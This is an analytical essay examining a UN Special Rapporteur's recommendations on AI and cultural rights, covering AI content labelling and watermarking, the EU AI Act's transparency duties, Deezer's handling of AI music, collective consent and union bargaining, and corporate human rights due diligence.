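Xanthaki bases her case for telling audiences about AI partly on the claim that purely synthetic material is not creative. In paragraph 10, she calls it vital to distinguish such material from human-driven content. She takes the distinction from a submission by Saudi Arabia, which is also the source of much of her account of creativity in paragraph 9.

Her best argument for this view is that writing a poem or cooking a dish draws on a person's past, ideas and family, and she values that process as well as the result. Miltner and colleagues similarly argue that a painter can be asked what a brushstroke was meant to do, whereas an AI system has nothing at stake in its choices. On this view, two identical songs could differ in creativity because of how they were made. Listeners couldn't hear the difference, so someone would need to tell them.

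The distinction is harder to apply to works made partly with AI. A songwriter may write the words and melody and have a model sing them. An illustrator may train a small model on her own drawings, generate 300 sketches and repaint one. Xanthaki accepts that AI "can be used creatively", so she would presumably not call either work purely synthetic, but she gives no test for deciding where human-driven content ends.

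Miltner and colleagues explain that under EU and UK copyright law, a work is original if it reflects the author's free and creative choices. They argue that this should hold whether or not a machine helped. The US Copyright Office protects AI output only where a human author has determined enough of its expressive elements. A court can apply such a test separately to a song's lyrics and vocals, but a label that says only "AI" or "human" describes the song as a whole.

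### How marks and detectors work

Marking adds a signal to a file so that software can recognise AI-generated content, while labelling gives people a visible notice, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains. Developers mainly use two kinds of mark.

Provenance metadata is a signed record attached to a file. The software that generates an image records that AI made it, computes a short code from the file's contents and signs both with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can then check whether the file or the record has changed. But the record is easy to lose. Screenshots don't include it, and some platforms remove it from uploaded files, so a file without a record may still be AI-generated.

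A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself. One method for text uses a secret key to divide the possible next words into two halves at every step, and the model favours one half. A person who doesn't know the key would choose favoured words about half the time. In a text of 200 words, that means about 100 favoured words, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. A count of 140 is more than five standard deviations above the average, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. In a text of 20 words, the same proportion is less than two standard deviations above the average, which is only weak evidence of a watermark.

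Paraphrasing or translating a text can remove this pattern. Zhao and colleagues showed in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (2023) that an attacker can similarly remove an image's watermark by adding random noise to the image and having another model reconstruct it. People who run an open model on their own computers can often switch the watermark off.

Detectors don't need the developer's cooperation because they look for traces that a model leaves by accident. Researchers at the streaming service Deezer reported 99.8 per cent accuracy in *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (2025), but warned that a detector can fail when someone alters the audio or uses a model it hasn't encountered. Detectors can also wrongly flag some groups' work more often than others'. When Liang and colleagues (2023) ran English essays by non-native speakers through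 seven text detectors available at the time, the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61 per cent of the essays as AI-generated.

A developer can also log its system's output, or digital fingerprints of that output, and check a suspect text against the log. The draft EU code on marking allowed this for content such as text, where metadata and watermarks are unreliable, according to Mondaq. The method works only for systems whose developers keep such logs.

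### The EU marking duty

Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in machine-readable form since 2 August 2026. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

The duty to show people a label is much narrower. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, it applies to those who use AI professionally and covers two kinds of content. The first is deepfakes, meaning images, audio or video that resemble real or plausible people, things or events and would falsely appear authentic. If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic or satirical work, the disclosure must not spoil the audience's enjoyment. The second is text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it or an editor has controlled its content.

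These rules do little about one of Xanthaki's examples, the AI-generated books that Amazon presents as the work of authors. A publisher can sell an AI-written novel in the EU without a visible label. The provider of the AI system must mark the text, but readers need a detection tool to find the mark, and few will use one.

A separate code of practice, published in June 2026, explains how to comply with the duties on marking and labelling. According to Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, the code recommends combining methods because no single technique is effective, reliable, robust and interoperable enough. Providers who sign it must also offer a way to check whether their systems made a piece of content. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission.

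This is the closest existing match for 70(a), although the standard is European, not global. The Commission also designed three optional icons: a basic one for AI involvement, one for fully AI-generated content and one for human work that AI has partly modified. An illustrator who repaints a generated sketch can label it more accurately with the third icon than with a simple "AI", but the icon doesn't show how much of the picture is hers.

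### Deezer

Deezer seems to go further than the EU rules require. Garina notes that platforms that only host or distribute other people's content generally don't count as professional users of AI under the draft guidelines. The final guidelines exclude playlists and recommender systems from the marking duty, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

In October 2026 Deezer received nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, according to its announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). It labels these tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations. They account for 1 to 3 per cent of streams, and up to 85 per cent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. Fraudsters typically upload large numbers of tracks and have bots play them to collect royalties. If AI tracks made up 2 per cent of streams and 85 per cent of those were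 still fraudulent, genuine plays of AI tracks would make up about 0.3 per cent of all streams.

So far, AI music has flooded Deezer's catalogue but taken very little of its audience. This doesn't refute CISAC's forecast for music creators' revenues. Deezer's figures don't show whether people dislike the tracks or never come across them, and a service that recommended AI music might have different results. The figures also don't cover music for advertisements or films, where a client may care more about the price than about who composed it.

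Deezer's policy meets much of 69(b), since human musicians no longer compete with synthetic tracks for a place in its recommendations. But Xanthaki addressed 69(b) to governments, and a company can reverse a voluntary policy at any time. The policy contributes much less to 69(k), because even without AI tracks the algorithm may still favour major-label stars over singers in minority languages.

Deezer also meets only part of 70(a). It identifies AI tracks, but its label doesn't carry over to other streaming services, as a common standard would require. A general AI label is a weak safeguard under 70(e) because listeners can't tell from it whose voice or song a track has distorted. The policy doesn't address 69(f), since musicians can't learn from it whether an AI company trained on their recordings.

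If people uploaded 80,000 human-made tracks a day and the detector wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of them as AI-generated, Deezer would hide 80 of them from its recommendations each day. Their creators would need a quick way to appeal.

### How audiences respond to labels

In a survey that Deezer commissioned from Ipsos in 2025, 97 per cent of respondents failed to tell AI-generated songs from a human-made one in a listening test. Forty per cent said they would skip AI music. Most of them would need a label to recognise it, though people don't always act as they say they will in surveys.

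*Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) reports six experiments in which participants valued art less when it was labelled as AI-made, even if they couldn't distinguish it from human work. Comparing AI-labelled with human-labelled art also made them rate the human-labelled art as more creative. These results suggest that labels could help governments carry out 69(b), although the experiments measured judgements rather than actual purchases.

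Participants also valued art less when they believed a person had made it with AI. An illustrator who repaints a generated sketch may therefore earn less if she labels it as AI-assisted, while a competitor who removes the metadata and doesn't disclose the AI use can charge full price.

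## Participation of artists and the duties of AI companies

Labels and training summaries disclose choices that a company has already made. Seven of Xanthaki's other recommendations concern who takes part in those choices and who is accountable for the harm. She asks governments to ensure the participation of everyone affected by AI (69(c)), human intervention and diverse development teams (69(h)), oversight and complaint procedures (69(n)), and due diligence by multinational companies (69(o)). She asks everyone involved in AI to introduce cultural rights impact assessments and staff training (70(b)), build data sets with communities' consent (70(f)), and encourage artists and AI experts to work together (70(i)).

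### Free, prior and informed consent

Recommendation 69(c) lists "free, prior and informed consent" among the means of participation. Consent is free if people give it without being pressured or manipulated, prior if they give it before the activity starts and with time to deliberate, and informed if they understand the activity's purpose, scale and risks.

The standard comes from the rights of Indigenous Peoples. Governments and companies had often moved these peoples off their land, or mined or flooded it, without asking them. A 1989 International Labour Organization convention made free and informed consent the normal condition for relocating them. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, applies the standard much more widely. Under article 11, states should provide redress for cultural, intellectual, religious and spiritual property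 taken without a people's consent.

A people gives or refuses this consent collectively, through its own representative institutions, as part of its right to self-determination. Lawyers still disagree about whether a refusal is always a veto, because article 19 of the Declaration requires states to consult "in order to obtain" consent before they adopt laws that affect Indigenous Peoples.

Collective consent suits works that copyright protects poorly. Xanthaki describes AI-generated fashion prints "inspired" by Maori or Nigerian motifs that don't acknowledge where the motifs came from. A traditional motif may be centuries old and have no identifiable author, so there may be nobody who could sue or sell a licence. But a community can still know what the motif means and when using it would be offensive.

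Her best example of consent in practice is Mila's project on speech recognition for Indigenous languages. Michael Running Wolf, whom she mistakenly describes as the head of the whole institute, leads the project. The communities decide what data to share. Unlike the illustrator with 200 drawings on her website, they have real bargaining power, because few recordings of their languages exist online and the researchers can't build the system without the speakers' help.

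### Who speaks for scattered artists

Read literally, 69(c) covers "all affected individuals and groups" and "all matters relating to AI". If every affected person had to consent to every such matter, governments could hardly pass an AI law, and no developer could release a model.

Xanthaki is more careful in paragraph 65, in the body of the report, where she asks for active and meaningful participation by the people whose data developers have used, effective participation by minorities, and free, prior and informed consent for Indigenous Peoples and "local populations". This graduated approach is workable, but she doesn't repeat it in the formal recommendations, and in 70(f) she extends free, prior and informed consent to "affected communities" in general. This has some precedent in 2009, when the UN committee that monitors the Covenant said that states should obtain the consent of minorities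 and other communities, as well as Indigenous Peoples, when their cultural resources are at risk. The danger is that governments will weaken the standard so that it fits everyone, and then offer Indigenous Peoples the weaker version.

Illustrators also differ from a people with its own institutions. Suppose 60 per cent reject a licence for AI training and 40 per cent want the fee. Collective consent would let the majority bind the minority, whereas each illustrator could decide about her own drawings if consent were individual. For most freelancers, 69(c) is probably better read to mean individual consent to the use of their works, combined with collective bargaining over the terms.

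Unions are the obvious representatives for bargaining. In December 2025, Equity asked its film and television members in Britain whether they would refuse digital scanning on set to secure AI protections. Three quarters of them voted, and 99 per cent of those said yes. The ballot was only indicative, so it didn't give members legal cover for refusing, but it showed that a union can find out what thousands of people on short contracts want.

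Some performers in the United States already negotiate rules on AI through their union. Video game performers in SAG-AFTRA went on strike in July 2024, largely over AI, and ratified a new contract a year later with about 95 per cent in favour. Employers who sign it must obtain consent for digital replicas and disclose how they will use them. Performers can suspend their consent during a strike, so that a studio can't use their replicas to replace them. But the contract binds game companies and gives performers no say over an AI developer that trains on footage of the finished game.

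Illustrators and composers often have no equivalent. Competition law may treat self-employed people who agree on prices as a cartel. The European Commission eased this in 2022 with guidelines that let many solo self-employed people bargain collectively with larger companies, but American freelancers still face the risk. Collecting societies can negotiate licences, but many represent publishers as well as authors. They also have little reason to speak for amateurs, who hold rights under article 15 too.

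Representation by membership or by number of works could also leave the most affected communities with few seats. APC and Derechos Digitales argue that the communities least represented in data systems are often the most affected by decisions made with those systems. A panel that reflected the training data would give most seats to people whose languages and styles the models already reproduce well.

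Participation may also achieve little. Nearly 1,000 participants, including authors' organisations, contributed to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, but in July 2025 a large coalition of right holders complained that the code ignored their concerns. Officials can hear objections in a consultation and proceed anyway. The video game performers got enforceable terms partly because they could stop work.

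### Teams, artists and impact assessments

Xanthaki begins recommendation 69(h) by demanding that AI systems are "never allowed to develop without human intervention". A company could satisfy this wording by having an employee approve each training run. In paragraph 67, she explains that she wants human control and evaluation, the possibility of revising a system, and periodic reviews that include the people affected. These requirements are much stricter, and a legislature would do better to copy paragraph 67 than the recommendation.

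Xanthaki calls multidisciplinary and culturally diverse teams a "minimum measure" against bias. A Tamil dancer on a development team might notice that a model gets the codified gestures of her art wrong, which an engineer could easily miss. But she would be an employee. Other dancers would not have chosen her to represent them, and she might have no power to delay a release. Diverse hiring can therefore improve a product without giving the affected community any part in the decision to release it.

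Recommendation 70(i) is similarly limited, because Xanthaki asks only that everyone "encourage" collaboration. In November 2024, a group of artists testing OpenAI's video generator Sora leaked access to it in protest. They objected that hundreds of artists were providing unpaid testing and publicity for a company worth many billions. OpenAI replied that participation was voluntary. The Sora programme would arguably have complied with 70(i), which does not cover pay, who owns the results, or whether artists are involved early enough to change the design.

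Xanthaki recommends cultural rights impact assessments in 70(b). These are studies of how a system could affect people's ability to create, take part in cultural life and benefit from their work. An ordinary review of an image generator might test for privacy violations and violent content. A cultural rights assessment would also cover whether the generator misrepresents sacred designs and whether it displaces the junior commissions through which illustrators learn their trade. Xanthaki doesn't give a method for these assessments, and she doesn't say who should pay for them or whether a bad result should block a release.

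In paragraph 66, Xanthaki calls for human rights impact assessments before models are deployed. By then, the developer has already trained the model. An assessment at that stage can still lead to better filters, but it comes too late for an author who didn't want her novel in the training data. A developer would need to do one assessment before collecting the data and another before release.

The EU's AI Act also requires some organisations to assess the effects of AI on fundamental rights, but only for certain high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and public services. Ordinary image and music generators don't fall into that category.

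### The UN Guiding Principles

Companies' duties in these recommendations are based on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The principles have three pillars: states have a duty to protect people from abuses by companies, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, and victims need access to effective remedies. The principles are not a treaty, and no court enforces them directly.

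For artists, the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights have a large advantage over the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, because they give companies a responsibility to respect the rights in the Covenant whether or not their home governments have ratified it. An American developer therefore has a responsibility to respect authors' rights under article 15, even though article 15 doesn't bind the United States.

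Companies meet this responsibility mainly through human rights due diligence, a continuing process of finding, preventing, reducing and accounting for harm. This applies, for example, to a company that sells a system that generates songs from written prompts.

The first step is to work out whom the system could harm. Session musicians on the training recordings may have received no payment or credit, users may imitate a living singer, and a ceremonial song may become the basis of a dance track. The company should consult the musicians themselves as well as the labels that license their recordings. If it can't address every harm at once, it should start with the most severe, judged by how grave they are, how many people they affect and how hard they are to undo. The ceremonial song could rank high although few people know it, because one recording's influence is hard to remove from a finished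 model.

The company's next duty depends on its part in the harm. If it copied recordings in violation of the musicians' rights, it caused the harm and should stop. If it lets users upload any voice without checking whose it is, it contributes to the imitations and should add a check. If fraudsters put songs generated with its product on a streaming service to collect royalties, it may be linked to the harm only through that product. It should then use whatever influence it has, for example by giving the service digital fingerprints of its output.

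The company then has to track whether these measures work. Suppose it tests its filter with 10,000 requests for a living singer's voice and the filter stops 9,700, a success rate of 97 per cent. At that rate, if users make a million such requests a month, 30,000 imitations get through. The company should publish both the success rate and the number of imitations that get through, since outsiders can't judge the scale of the problem from the percentage alone.

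A singer whose voice is imitated despite a company's safeguards needs a remedy. The company could take down the track, block further imitations and pay her. Under the Guiding Principles, a company that caused or contributed to a harm should help repair it, but one that is merely linked to the harm need not. Companies therefore have an incentive to describe themselves as merely linked, which is one reason the singer needs somebody independent to appeal to.

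Recommendation 69(n) calls for independent oversight and accessible complaint procedures. One such procedure already exists under the guidelines for multinational companies of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. About 50 governments, including that of the United States, have agreed to run contact points that hear complaints against companies under these guidelines. Complaining is free and doesn't require a lawyer. But the contact points offer mediation, which a company can decline, and they can't award damages.

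The process also has to fit the country. In its submission, Human Rights Myanmar called for "heightened due diligence" in repressive and conflict-affected places. There, the music company would have to ask who could obtain records showing which user generated a protest song. That question matters less for a user in Denmark.

### Which companies 69(o) reaches

In paragraph 69(o), Xanthaki recommends that governments "require" multinational companies "operating in the cultural and creative sectors" to develop AI openly, fairly and with respect for people's rights, following international standards on due diligence. Requiring this would turn a responsibility that companies already have into a legal obligation.

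The description of the companies is less satisfactory. Netflix, Spotify and Universal Music clearly operate in the cultural sector, but OpenAI and Google sell general-purpose models that produce tax advice and software as well as songs. A government could argue that such developers belong to the technology sector and are outside the recommendation. Paragraph 46 provides a good case against this reading. Xanthaki lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI and Copilot there while discussing the few platforms that dominate the distribution of cultural content, and it would be odd for her to exclude the companies she criticises most. But a legislator who read only the formal recommendation might never see that paragraph.

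The word "multinational" in 69(o) excludes a developer that operates in a single country, even if it has copied a great deal of music. The Guiding Principles apply to companies of every size, so 69(o) is narrower than the standard it refers to.

The phrase "AI development" in 69(o) creates another gap. A film studio that buys an image generator and stops hiring storyboard artists hasn't developed any AI. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), which Xanthaki cites, covers states and businesses that, like this studio, buy and use AI without developing it. It stresses that the responsibility to respect human rights applies at every stage of a system's life.

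### Law and company practice in 2025 and 2026

The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights found that AI regulation is shifting from voluntary guidelines towards binding law but has large gaps. The Council of Europe's AI convention, for example, lets each country decide how far its measures apply to private companies that are not acting for the state. The group also concluded that many businesses were only beginning to understand how the AI they use affects human rights. A June 2026 report by the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights makes due diligence the central concept for states' obligations on AI, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *artificial intelligence (AI)*.

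The EU has narrowed the law that comes closest to the recommendation in 69(o), its 2024 directive on corporate sustainability due diligence, which requires large companies in all sectors to look for human rights abuses and act on them. The directive originally covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. After amendments that negotiators agreed in December 2025, it covers only EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and foreign companies with more than €1.5 billion in turnover inside the EU. These companies don't have to comply until July 2029.

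Google, Microsoft, Meta and Spotify are well above the new threshold. Deezer and the French model developer Mistral have too few employees, and music generators such as Suno and Udio almost certainly earn too little in Europe. The companies whose products compete most directly with musicians may therefore have no due diligence obligation under the directive. Even for companies above the threshold, the directive's annex does not specifically list article 15. A general clause on other Covenant rights covers it, but only if the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm.

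Voluntary reporting by companies is uneven. Microsoft and Meta have human rights policies based on the Guiding Principles and have reported on how they apply them. In 2019, Google commissioned a human rights assessment of a tool that recognises celebrities in films and photographs. It restricted the tool to approved customers and let celebrities opt out. This is close to what Xanthaki wants from 70(b), although the assessment covered one narrow product and people better able than most to defend themselves.

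OpenAI's 2024 safety report on GPT-4o described filters against imitating voices and producing music. Those filters concern the model's output, and musicians whose recordings were used in training would have learned little from the report about their own position. OpenAI had also announced Media Manager, a tool to let creators specify how developers may use their works, but did not deliver it by 2025 as planned. Proper due diligence would have required the company to track the missed commitment and explain it publicly.

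### Paperwork and liability

Critics of due diligence say that it rewards companies for producing documents. A company can hire consultants, interview ten musicians, publish an eighty-page assessment and release the product unchanged. It chooses the questions and pays the people who answer them. Small developers are also less able to afford the process than large ones, so a badly designed duty could harm competition without helping any artists.

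The usual reply is that courts and regulators can enforce the process, and some evidence from France supports this. A 2017 French law obliges very large companies to publish a "vigilance plan". A postal workers' union sued La Poste over its plan, and in 2023 a Paris court found the company's map of risks too general. It ordered La Poste to draw up a more precise one and to set up a whistleblowing system after consulting the unions. An appeal court upheld the decision in June 2025. The case shows that judges can reject empty paperwork and that workers' representatives can bring the claim. However, the union won only better paperwork, and nobody received compensation.

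Compensation depends on civil liability, which lets victims sue for damages. The EU directive originally contained a common rule on liability, but the amendments removed it and left liability to national law. National authorities can still fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. These fines may deter companies, but the money goes to the state rather than to victims.

Liability would also work better for some artists than for others. A singer can point to a cloned voice and the date it appeared, but an illustrator who has lost a third of her commissions would have to prove that a particular company's failure caused the loss, when her clients may have switched to several different image generators or cut their budgets. For such diffuse losses, a collective payment such as the compensation fund is probably more realistic than thousands of lawsuits.

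### The October 2026 report on measuring cultural rights

Xanthaki next worked on how a government could tell whether it had succeeded in carrying out these recommendations. In its *Call for contributions on assessing the implementation of cultural rights*, the Culture Committee of UCLG, a worldwide organisation of local governments, describes her report planned for October 2026 as a source of benchmarks for accountability and progress. She has since presented the report to the General Assembly as "Assessing the implementation of cultural rights". According to the committee, it contains indicators that help states monitor cultural rights nationally, guided by the UN Human Rights Office's human rights indicators.

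In its account, the committee mentions neither AI nor due diligence by companies, and indicators for states are at best an indirect measure of what a developer does. Such indicators could still be useful for 69(n) and 69(o). The Human Rights Office distinguishes between a state's legal commitments, its efforts to carry them out and the results for people. For complaints about AI, a government could record whether artists have a legal right to complain, how many complaints an independent body decides each year, and how many of the artists who win receive a remedy. The independent body could count its own decisions, but the government would need companies or artists to report whether the remedies were provided.
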